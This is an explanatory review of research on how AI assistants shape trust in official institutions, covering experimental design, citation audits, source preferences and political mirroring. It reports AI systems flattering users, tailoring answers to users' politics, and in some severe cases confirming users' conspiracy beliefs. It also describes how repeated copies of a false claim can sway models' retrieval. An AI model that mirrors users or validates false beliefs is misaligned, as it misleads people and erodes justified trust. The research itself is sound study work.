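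Unequal drop-out is a more serious threat, because it undoes the randomisation. In the HPV trial, 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups began the session but never answered the main question, compared with 11 in the group that received no message and 9 in the group that read the government pages. Parents who dropped out were already slightly more hesitant about vaccines.

Suppose 100 people have an average trust score of 50 out of 100, and ten of them, who each score 20, get annoyed with the assistant and leave the study. The average among the remaining 90 is about 53, although nobody's trust has changed. Adjusting for each person's earlier score would correct this error, but it would not help if the people who left were the ones whose trust the assistant would have lowered.

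Researchers can limit the bias from drop-out by keeping everyone they randomised in the analysis. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which reports experiments on conspiracy theories about two political shootings. They assumed that people who left had not changed their views. They also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far unequal drop-out could distort the result. If 90% of the assistant group and 95% of the comparison group finish, researchers remove the most trusting members of the comparison group until the two rates match, then recalculate the effect. They then return to the full comparison group and repeat the process, removing the least trusting members instead. The true effect on people who would finish in either group should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error,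 provided that the assistant did not also keep some people in the study who would otherwise have left.

Drop-out can also become unequal at later follow-ups. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), between 93% and 98% of each group returned after ten days. After two months, 92% of those who had read a textbook passage returned, compared with 80% of those who had chatted with a neutral AI.

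People who volunteer for experiments may differ from ordinary users. Many belong to online survey panels, and the parents in the HPV trial were more familiar with AI than most. Paid conversations also differ from ordinary ones. In the election experiments reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics.

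Screening narrows the sample further. Costello, Pennycook and Rand started their first experiment with 3,988 records and analysed 1,290, mainly because many people named no conspiracy theory they believed. Such screening suits a study of believers, but the average effect on all users could be much smaller.

Finally, the assistant may change during the study. If a developer updates the model at the end of March, and most of the comparison group takes part in March, the researchers cannot tell the effect of the month from the effect of the assistant. All groups should therefore run at the same time. Sehgal and colleagues also used a dated version of GPT-4o that would not change during the study. Costello, Pennycook and Rand switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 between their two experiments, but repeated the standard conversation in the second, so each comparison used a single model.

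Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's views, which is somewhat reassuring. But those models all date from 2025, and the study measured opinions on policy, so it cannot establish that a new model will have the same effect on trust.

### How many people the study needs

Effects on trust are likely to be small, and small effects need large samples. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

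People per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a d of 0.10 is 2.5 points. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

Detecting an effect of d = 0.10 requires about 1,570 people per group. In one of their two experiments, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found an increase in trust in the official explanation of d = 0.19 compared with an irrelevant chat, which would take about 435 people per group to detect. Compared with a static fact sheet, the difference was only 0.08, which would take about 2,450 per group.

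Measuring trust beforehand lets the study use a much smaller sample. If the earlier score has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one, it accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in later scores. Adjusting for it cuts the required sample by the same percentage, from 1,570 to about 565 per group for a d of 0.10, and from 435 to about 157 for a d of 0.19. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 25%, which matters for a follow-up many weeks later, when people's answers will have drifted.

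If researchers expect a fifth of participants to drop out, they need to recruit about 706 per group to finish with 565. Detecting a difference in the assistant's effect between two political parties takes four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect, if that difference is as large as the overall effect and each party makes up half the sample.

### What remains weeks later

An assistant's immediate effect may be mostly temporary. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. Measuring only right after the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect almost sevenfold.

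The comparison group is still necessary at follow-up. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Americans in every group did better a week later on claims they had already seen. Without the other groups, this would have looked like a lasting benefit of the chatbot. Including some new statements in each round helps show when people have improved only on claims they have already seen.

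Researchers should also test separately whether the groups still differ and whether the difference has shrunk, as *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) does. If a 3-point effect is significant on the first day and a 2-point effect is not significant two weeks later, the study has not shown that the effect faded, because the change from 3 to 2 could easily be due to chance.

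The trouble is that a smaller effect requires a much larger sample. If only a third of an effect remains, detecting it takes nine times as many people. Lin and colleagues therefore used a more sensitive method, the persistence analysis, which others have since adopted. It relates each person's change at follow-up to the same person's immediate change:

(t₂ − t₀) = b₀ + b₁ × (t₁ − t₀) + b₂ × t₀

The trust scores come from before the conversation (t₀), straight after it (t₁) and weeks later (t₂). The number of interest is b₁, the share of the immediate change that remains at t₂, which is 1 if none of the change has faded and 0 if all of it has. Someone whose trust rises from 40 to 50 and then slips back to 43 has kept 3 of the 10 points, or 30%.

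In the US election experiment, Lin and colleagues estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. The method they used for this estimate gave a significant result in 85% of their simulated scenarios, compared with 41% for a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up. In their real data, the direct comparison showed an effect about 26% as large as the original and not significantly different from zero.

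The persistence analysis is not a causal estimate, because how much each person changed was not randomized, only which conversation they had. Something other than the conversation may have shifted a person's answers both immediately afterward and at follow-up. Lin and colleagues think this unlikely, since the first two measurements were only about eight minutes apart.

Random error in people's answers is harder to dismiss. Someone whose trust in the bureau is always about 50 might carelessly mark 44 the first time and 50 the next two times. This would look like a 6-point gain that lasted in full, although their trust never changed. Controlling for the first score does not solve this. If nobody's trust ever changes, and random error limits the correlation between any two rounds of answers to 0.8, the formula gives a b₁ of 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 0.44. The researchers would report that 44% of the effect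 had persisted, although there was no effect.

The simulations did not cover this case, because they included no random error in the first two scores. That error may matter little when the assistant changes people's answers a lot, or when people remember and repeat their first answer, but it matters a great deal for an effect of 2 or 3 points on trust.

Running the same analysis on the group that had an irrelevant chat is a useful check, because a similar b₁ there would show that the figure does not depend on the assistant. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups on this measure, and describe their persistence results as only suggestive. The causal estimate remains the difference at follow-up between the groups as randomised, even when it is imprecise.

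### Combining experiments with audits

An experiment can measure how an undermining answer affects trust. To learn how often an assistant gives such answers, researchers need an audit, in which they put many realistic questions to the assistant and classify its answers. Researchers need both methods because Akbulut and colleagues found that how often their model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

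The two kinds of evidence fit together in one formula:

Average effect on trust = sum, over all framings, of (how often the framing occurs × its effect on trust)

Suppose an audit collects 100 answers about an inflation figure that is accurate, and an experiment measures what each framing does to trust in the bureau:

| Framing of the answer | Answers out of 100 | Effect on trust | Contribution to the average |
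|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 70 | +2 points | +1.4 |
| Neutral | 20 | 0 points | 0 |
| Undermining | 10 | −12 points | −1.2 |
| All answers | 100 | | +0.2 |

If a million people ask the question, 100,000 of them lose 12 points of trust in an accurate figure, a harm that the average of +0.2 hides. Researchers should report each row as well as the total, and make a separate table for inaccurate figures, where a loss of trust could be an improvement.

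The effects in the third column must come from an experiment that randomly assigns the framing. If people chat freely, those who receive supportive answers may already differ from those who receive undermining ones. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate this problem with a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll makes it worse. Their conversations differ because the two people differ, and they may well have held different views of democratic institutions before the chat. Similarly, a user who already distrusts the bureau may ask leading questions that draw out undermining answers. Even with random assignment, the supportive and undermining versions should be equally long and detailed, so that researchers can attribute any difference in trust to the framing.

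The formula also assumes that people who receive an undermining answer in real life react like the people in the experiment. If these answers go mostly to users who already have little trust in the bureau to lose, the effect on them might be −4 instead of −12, and the average would rise to +1.0. If they go mostly to people who are just starting to have doubts, the effect might be −20, and the average would fall to −0.6. The audit should therefore phrase its questions as different kinds of users would, and the experiment's results should be reported separately for the same groups.

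An audit's questions should also resemble what people ask. The practical requests that Zu described made up 89.5% of users' political messages. An audit made up only of arguments about whether the government fakes its statistics would probably find far more answers that undermine trust than most users see.

Splitting the work this way makes it easier to keep up with new models, since an audit needs no participants. If an update cut the undermining answers from 10 to 5 in 100 and made the other five supportive, researchers could update the estimated average from +0.2 to +0.9 without running a new experiment. They would need to repeat the experiment only if they had reason to think the new model's supportive or undermining answers affected people differently from the old model's.

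## Which sources assistants believe and how they cite them

When a web search returns both the statistics bureau's inflation figure of 3% and the private analyst's 7%, the language model calculates a probability for each possible continuation of its answer. It might assign 80% to "3" and 15% to "7". These probabilities depend on patterns the model learned in training and on the retrieved passages.

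Researchers already knew that models tend to favour passages that closely match the question, agree with what the model learned in training, or contain a frequently repeated claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether the name of the source also matters.

### Government first, social media last

Models have already learned a great deal about real inflation figures and real agencies, which would make the effect of naming a source harder to measure. Schuster and colleagues therefore invented both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other things, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. For example, two tables might describe the same fictional person identically except for the date of birth. The invented sources were government agencies (such as the civil registry of a fictional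 town), local newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts.

The model then answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to answer A, once with the sources named and once without:

Source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when the civil registry supports A and a social media user supports B, the source preference is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as rating one date as more likely. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models often favour an answer for its position.

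In tests of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, every model favoured a fact with a named source over one without. Overall, the models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

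Asking a model which source is more credible cannot reliably replace this test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model named one kind of source as more credible but significantly favoured the other when it had to choose between facts.

Neither fact in a pair is true, so the experiment measures which sources a model prefers but not whether it can tell which source is right. A model could favour the government by the same 15 points whether the government is right or wrong. The researchers do not recommend any particular ranking of sources, and they note that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions.

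### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues next set one government source against social media in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference | Which version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
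| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy of a statement changed the models' answers far more than a second witness did, which is almost the opposite of what O'Neill's warning about copied sources implies they should do. Someone who wants to discredit an official figure could exploit this by publishing the same false claim on many pages, although a search tool that removes duplicates would make this harder.

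The researchers told the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. They then retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They recorded the answers an unchanged copy (the "teacher") gave when each table appeared once, and trained a second copy (the "student") to give the same answers even when one of the tables appeared twice.

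The trained model, when prompted to consider the sources, was much less sensitive to repetition. When a claim from a government source conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method also worked on government and social media sources, although the training used only newspapers and individuals. Before training, this model favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points, and the repetition effect of 33.2 points outweighed that preference. After training, the preference was 9.1 points and the repetition effect was 7.2.

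### Why today's assistants may behave differently

Unlike an invented civil registry, a real agency has a track record, and a model will have learned about its successes, scandals and critics from years of reporting. A model might therefore favour government agencies in general but not one that has often been in the news for its mistakes. The invented facts were also equally plausible, whereas in real disputes one side's claim is often much more likely to be true. A model would probably reject a claim that NASA faked the moon landings, whichever source it came from.

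The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first or searching for more evidence. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. A current assistant can run another search, compare how two sources collected their data, or report that they disagree. The order Schuster and colleagues found is therefore a good hypothesis to test on current assistants with real agencies, but we cannot infer from it how often those assistants side with a statistics bureau.

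### How often assistants cite government websites

Citations are easier to study in current products, because researchers can count them. The share that goes to government websites varies widely. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that government and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the 10,959 citations in answers to English questions. ChatGPT cited government sites most often (26.4% of its citations), while Google's AI Overviews leaned towards commercial health sites (25.7%).

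In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most-cited websites received only 23.8% of all citations. Government sites received 33% of that share, or about 8% of all citations. Smaller agencies outside the top 25 would add to that figure. But the government category also includes PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles, which usually do not give an official account.

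*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of citations in Chinese-language AI search went to government sources and about 69% went to news media, industry portals, social media and independent creators. The audits asked about different topics and classified websites differently, so language is only one possible reason for the gap in government share.

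Assistants seem to be selective about which search results they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the websites they cite are more authoritative than the search results overall, and that only 1–2% of citations are invented. However, the study measured authority with Tranco, which ranks websites by popularity, so a popular site that publishes rumours could rank far above a county election office.

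Some of the pages that assistants cite are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the cited pages they could retrieve and classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT and 27.8% for Copilot. These pages can be accurate, but AI makes it very easy to publish one claim in hundreds of slightly different versions. Simple duplicate removal would miss these versions, and nobody has shown whether current assistants would count them as independent support.

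A citation count also cannot show whether the assistant agrees with the source. An answer can link to the bureau's inflation figure and then argue that it is too low.

### Naming an authority without linking to it

A user can check an official statement more easily if the answer links to it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for links in 489,283 real exchanges from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Each exchange consisted of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or a report, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

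The true gap is probably smaller. When a reviewer examined about 20 of the answers that the software had flagged as invoking an authority, only 67% did. Applying that rate to the whole collection would cut the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved conversations may also omit links that users saw on screen. Perplexity cites web pages by design, but only 0.5% of its answers in these records contain a written address, because it stores its sources separately. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025. When Allaham and Diakopoulos collected answers directly from the four products, with ChatGPT's web search switched on, 91.2% of the answers cited at least one source. The 1.33% is therefore a poor estimate of what people see when a current assistant searches the web.

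Biswas and Lin also sorted users' replies into three groups. Suppose an assistant has just written that, according to official figures, prices rose 3%:

| Label | What the user does | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Carries on without questioning the answer | "So what pay rise should I ask for?" |
| Checking | Asks for evidence or confirmation | "Which official figures?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer or offers a correction | "No, it was 4%." |

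A reply that both asked for evidence and disputed the answer counted as challenging. An AI model assigned the labels. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the qualifying answers and accepted the rest. Accepting is weak evidence of trust, because the records don't include clicks. A user who opened the bureau's website, confirmed the figure and moved on would count as accepting.

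Questioning was no less common when an answer invoked an authority. After adjusting for the topic, the length of the answer and several other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 18% higher for these answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 7% higher. For answers with a web address, the increases were 73% and 86% in a similar analysis with less detailed adjustments. Refusals were also associated with more checking and, especially, more challenging.

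When an answer expressed uncertainty, checking rose by 10% and challenging by 4%, both relative to accepting. Uncertainty was the only feature that significantly increased checking relative to challenging. This effect was small, but it was stronger in conversations that began with a request for technical help.

These correlations do not show that links make people suspicious, since disputed questions may attract both more links and more arguments. Much of the questioning also came from a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged at least about 70% of answers. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. But about three-quarters of that difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation,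 so most of it reflects some conversations being more argumentative throughout.

### How accurately assistants describe public services

An assistant's answer may not agree with the official page it links to. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, and its collaborators tested whether AI models give correct information about public services in the United Kingdom (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). Their test, CitizenQuery-UK, contains 22,066 questions and reference answers on matters such as benefits, taxes and immigration. An AI model wrote them from the text of gov.uk, the government's website.

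The researchers tested 11 models. They used software to split each model's answer into separate claims, and a small AI model to decide whether the reference answer supported each one. They then calculated a score:

Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the model's answer

Recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer (up to a maximum of 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

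For example, if the reference contains 8 facts and the model makes 12 claims, 9 of which the reference supports, precision is 0.75, recall is 1, and the score is 0.86. The 3 unsupported claims lower the score even if they are true, because the reference doesn't mention them.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but some answers were very bad. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but others scored so much lower that its average was only 0.81. The Open Data Institute gives examples of errors from other models. Llama 3.1 8B stated that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. A user who applies for that grant and is turned down may well blame the government.

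The models almost never declined to answer, and in the main test none declined more than 1.4% of questions. When the researchers showed the models three example answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, but five of those six scored lower.

The scoring formula counts supported claims instead of distinct facts, so repeating a correct claim can raise an answer's score. This may have helped Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest average although it made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference and often repeated information. The models had no web search, so an assistant that looks up gov.uk could do better.

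CitizenQuery-UK treats gov.uk as the only correct source, so it measures whether answers agree with what the government says. That is reasonable for a question about who can claim a grant, because the government sets the rules. It would be a poor test of answers about whether the grant reduced poverty, because the government could be wrong about that.

News questions may be harder. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure does not separate out the failures on sources.

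### A vetted archive or the open web

A public service could try to avoid bad sources by limiting its assistant to material that editors have approved. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. They studied Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent website about the EU. Its assistant answered 287 questions twice, once from the site's archive of expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

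The archive was more trustworthy but covered much less. Reviewers found that answers based on it addressed the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. The archive dated from 2011 to 2013, so it contained little about recent developments. In those cases the assistant usually replied that it did not have enough information. When the archive answers did address the question, reviewers judged 87% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers.

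Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they examined. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. Reviewers often objected that a source was partisan or an opinion piece. In the archive answers, 6% had a flagged source, but reviewers could flag those sources only for being out of date, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Reviewers also knew which answers came from the web, and usually only one person reviewed each answer.

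Readers would have struggled to tell from the writing which web answers had flagged sources. Those answers addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%) and were not significantly worse at staying on topic or avoiding made-up claims.

The assistant's standing instructions included a list of trusted websites to use, but the list helped only a little. When the researchers reran the questions, 21% of citations went to those websites with the list and 12% without it.

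The choice of sources also changed for no obvious reason. In the original web-search answers, including those the students reviewed, the assistant never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the later test it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The researchers used the same model, questions and search tool, but they asked for citations in a different format and ran the test a few days later. An audit of one setup may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both use the same model.

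### Rules from the wrong country

An assistant that relies on official sources can still mislead the user if those sources belong to another country's government. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public institutions, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". None of the prompts named a country. They tested each prompt in English and Chinese with three different standing instructions, and recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

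All seven models were more likely to describe Chinese rules when the prompt was in Chinese and US rules when it was in English. With no added instructions, the four American models described only US rules in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts and only Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Many of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general.

Telling the models to give a single answer made them much more likely to pick one country. With that instruction, 74.5% of answers to English prompts across all seven models described US rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts described Chinese rules. A developer who tells an assistant to be direct may therefore make this error more common.

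Immigrants and international students are especially exposed to this problem, because they may prefer to ask in a language not associated with the country where they live. English speakers outside the United States face it too. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI tax advice based on US rules.

The 60 prompts were much shorter than most real questions, and users often mention where they live. An assistant may also have access to their location. The results therefore show which country models default to when they have no other information. They do not measure how many users receive the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask where the user lives, or state at the start which country an answer applies to. Otherwise, a Chinese speaker in Canada might read about China's unemployment insurance, find that the local office applies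 different rules, and conclude that the office is wrong.

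## How assistants present disputed official claims to different users

Two assistants can rely on the same official figure and still leave users with opposite impressions of the bureau that published it, largely because they word their answers differently. An assistant's wording may change with what the user has said about politics.

### Six ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks, "Did prices really rise only 3% last year?" The statistics bureau has published that figure, and a private analyst puts it at 7%. An assistant could answer in any of these ways:

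| Framing | Example of an answer | What it implies about the bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Plain endorsement | "Yes, prices rose 3%." | Its figure is simply a fact |
| Endorsement with reasons | "Yes, 3% looks right. The bureau collects prices from thousands of shops, and two independent trackers got 2.8% and 3.3%." | It is reliable on this point, for reasons the user can check |
| Attribution | "The bureau reports that prices rose 3%." | It is the responsible body, but it could be right or wrong |
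| Even-handed summary | "The bureau says 3%. A private analyst says 7% and argues that the bureau undercounts rent." | It is one of two comparable sources |
| Insinuating hedge | "Officially it was 3%, though many people find that hard to believe." | It may be hiding something |
| Refusal | "I can't take a position on disputed economic figures." | Its figure is too controversial to confirm |

The even-handed summary is fair when the evidence is divided. But if the analyst surveyed only a dozen shops, giving each figure one sentence makes a weak challenge look as strong as the bureau's own data. The effect of attribution depends heavily on the verb. Most readers will take "the bureau reports" as routine, while "the bureau claims" suggests that the writer has doubts. A refusal can also raise suspicion if the assistant readily discusses inflation in other countries.

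If the bureau's figure is wrong, the most useful answer is a criticism with reasons, such as "No, it was probably nearer 5%. The bureau left out new rental contracts and has since published a correction." This would rightly lower the user's trust in the figure. The insinuating hedge also lowers trust, but the user can't tell whether the doubt is deserved.

A framing such as hedging helps users judge official figures only if the assistant uses it at different rates for accurate and inaccurate figures. Suppose an assistant hedges on 60% of inaccurate figures and 10% of accurate ones. Users who trust a figure less when the assistant hedges on it will get better at telling the two apart. If the assistant hedges on 30% of both, the same users will reject more figures, both accurate and inaccurate, without getting better at spotting the inaccurate ones.

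### Testing whether the answer depends on the user

An assistant might plainly endorse a disputed official claim to a user who seems to trust the government, but hedge in a way that insinuates doubt to one who doesn't. Shifting an answer towards the views a user has revealed is called mirroring. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six AI systems for mirroring in 7,500 scripted conversations.

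Invented users chatted about a topic over several messages, stating a view on it, then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. On each topic, the scripts differed only in the user's views, which Timoneda assigned at random. Other users asked the question without revealing any views, to show how each system answers a stranger.

The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. The pizza topic was a control to test whether the systems adapt to users when nothing is at stake, and all six did.

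Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer took a position and scored the position from 0 to 10. Both were among the systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

Timoneda counted refusals as results instead of discarding them, and classed an answer as a refusal if the system declined to give its own view, even if it described both sides at length. Under that rule, the even-handed summary and the refusal in the table above would both count as refusals. That makes sense for abortion, but the two responses imply different things about a statistics bureau, so an audit of official claims should record them separately.

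### The mirroring slope

Among the answers that took a position, Timoneda measured mirroring with a regression, which fits a straight line to the scores:

Position of the answer = a + b × (user's view) + c × (times the user has pressed)

For most topics, the user's view runs from −2 (strongly on one side) to +2 (strongly on the other). The mirroring slope, b, is the number of points the answer moves towards the user for each step in the user's view. The slope is 1 if a system's average answers to the five kinds of user are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and 0 if every user gets a 9. It measures consistency, not accuracy, so a system that told everyone vaccines were dangerous would also have a slope of 0.

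The results on vaccine safety are the closest to a dispute over official information. A score of 10 matches the scientific consensus that vaccines are safe and effective:

| System | Average first answer when the user revealed no views | Mirroring slope | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.80 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.44 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.98 | 0.70 | 0% |
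| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.62 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.00 | 0.61 | 9% |

The slope amounts to a difference between the strongest sceptic and the strongest believer of about a quarter of a point for GPT and 2.8 points for Grok. The straight line does not show an oddity in Grok's answers, which averaged 5.21 for strong sceptics but only 3.71 for moderate ones.

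The slope also does not capture changes that affect every user. Claude averaged 8.44 when the user had revealed nothing, but at least 9.87 for every group that had stated a view, including the sceptics. Gemma adapted partly by refusing, which it did 47% of the time with strong sceptics and no more than 5% of the time with anyone else.

These vaccine figures come from an appendix and GPT-5.5 was the only judge, but the climate change results, which used both judges, make the figures more credible. Grok again had the largest slope (0.56), followed by Gemma (0.20), and no other assistant exceeded 0.03. Most of Grok's answers to climate sceptics accepted that people cause warming but played down how serious it is. Between a fifth and a third took the sceptic's side outright.

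An assistant can agree with scientists without supporting a public body. If a health agency departs from the scientific consensus, an assistant that keeps to the consensus will contradict the agency. An assistant can also call vaccines safe while describing the agency that approved them as corrupt. To measure whether an assistant mirrors users' views of an institution, researchers could write user personas who trust or distrust the statistics bureau and have them ask about accurate and inaccurate figures. A good assistant would endorse the accurate figures and criticise the inaccurate ones, and its answers on both would barely change with the user's trust in the bureau (a slope near 0).

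### What refusals can hide

On abortion, GPT refused 7% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.40 (legal in nearly all cases) for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma refused all 900 times. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. Many audits score a refusal as 5, the middle of the scale, which makes Claude and Gemma both look neutral, even though Claude was far more likely to take a position with one political group than with the others.

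Some systems also revealed a leaning before they refused to answer. DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but many of their earlier replies had agreed with the user. By the user's last statement of their views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Similarly, an assistant could sympathise with a user's complaints about the statistics bureau for several messages and then decline to say whether the 3% was right, and an audit that scored only the final answer would record no position.

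Grok's answers on a new subject also varied with users' views on abortion. After the abortion questions, users who had not mentioned guns asked whether people should "just have free access to guns". When Grok took a position, it replied with only "Yes" 35% of the time to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who favoured abortion rights. If assistants treat official information the same way, a user who complains about vaccines might then get a more suspicious answer about vote counting, but Timoneda did not test this.

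### How Grok changed between versions

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. On this scale, 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal:

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.2 | 29% | 4.4 |
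| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.1 | 15% | 5.1 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.3 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.9 | 33% | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.0 | 16% | 0.8 |

Grok 3 sided with users at both ends of the political scale. Grok 4.3 still sides with conservatives but no longer with strong liberals, and it answers conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an auditor tracking only the average would have noticed little of this change.

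Some of these averages are based on few answers. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strongly conservative users only twice in 150 answers. The comparison also used a single judge, and it cannot show whether xAI, the company that makes Grok, intended the change. Timoneda needed the saved February conversations to make the comparison because Grok 3 can no longer be queried. Those conversations covered only abortion, so they cannot show whether Grok's answers about vaccines also changed.

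### When users bring doubtful beliefs

Scripted users show what a system will do, but not how often real people put it in that position. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations and rate how far each could distort the user's picture of reality:

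| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a small error pass, such as a mistaken statistic |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief, leaves a misperception unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes information up |

The severe level appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic estimates that mild cases of this and two related problems occur in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. That is probably an underestimate, because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to mention it.

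Claude more often agreed too strongly with what the user already believed than invented a falsehood, which it seldom did. In one group of severe cases, users thought that relatives, colleagues, government agencies or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Claude told them they were right, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users' stories grew more elaborate as the conversations went on.

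These rates cover false beliefs of every kind, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling, so severe distortions about public institutions must be rarer than 1 in 1,300. The mild category may matter more for everyday trust. For example, an assistant might polish a user's angry letter without correcting its claim that inflation was 12% last year.

The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (including "none"), so a model could confuse mild with moderate cases quite often and still meet that standard.

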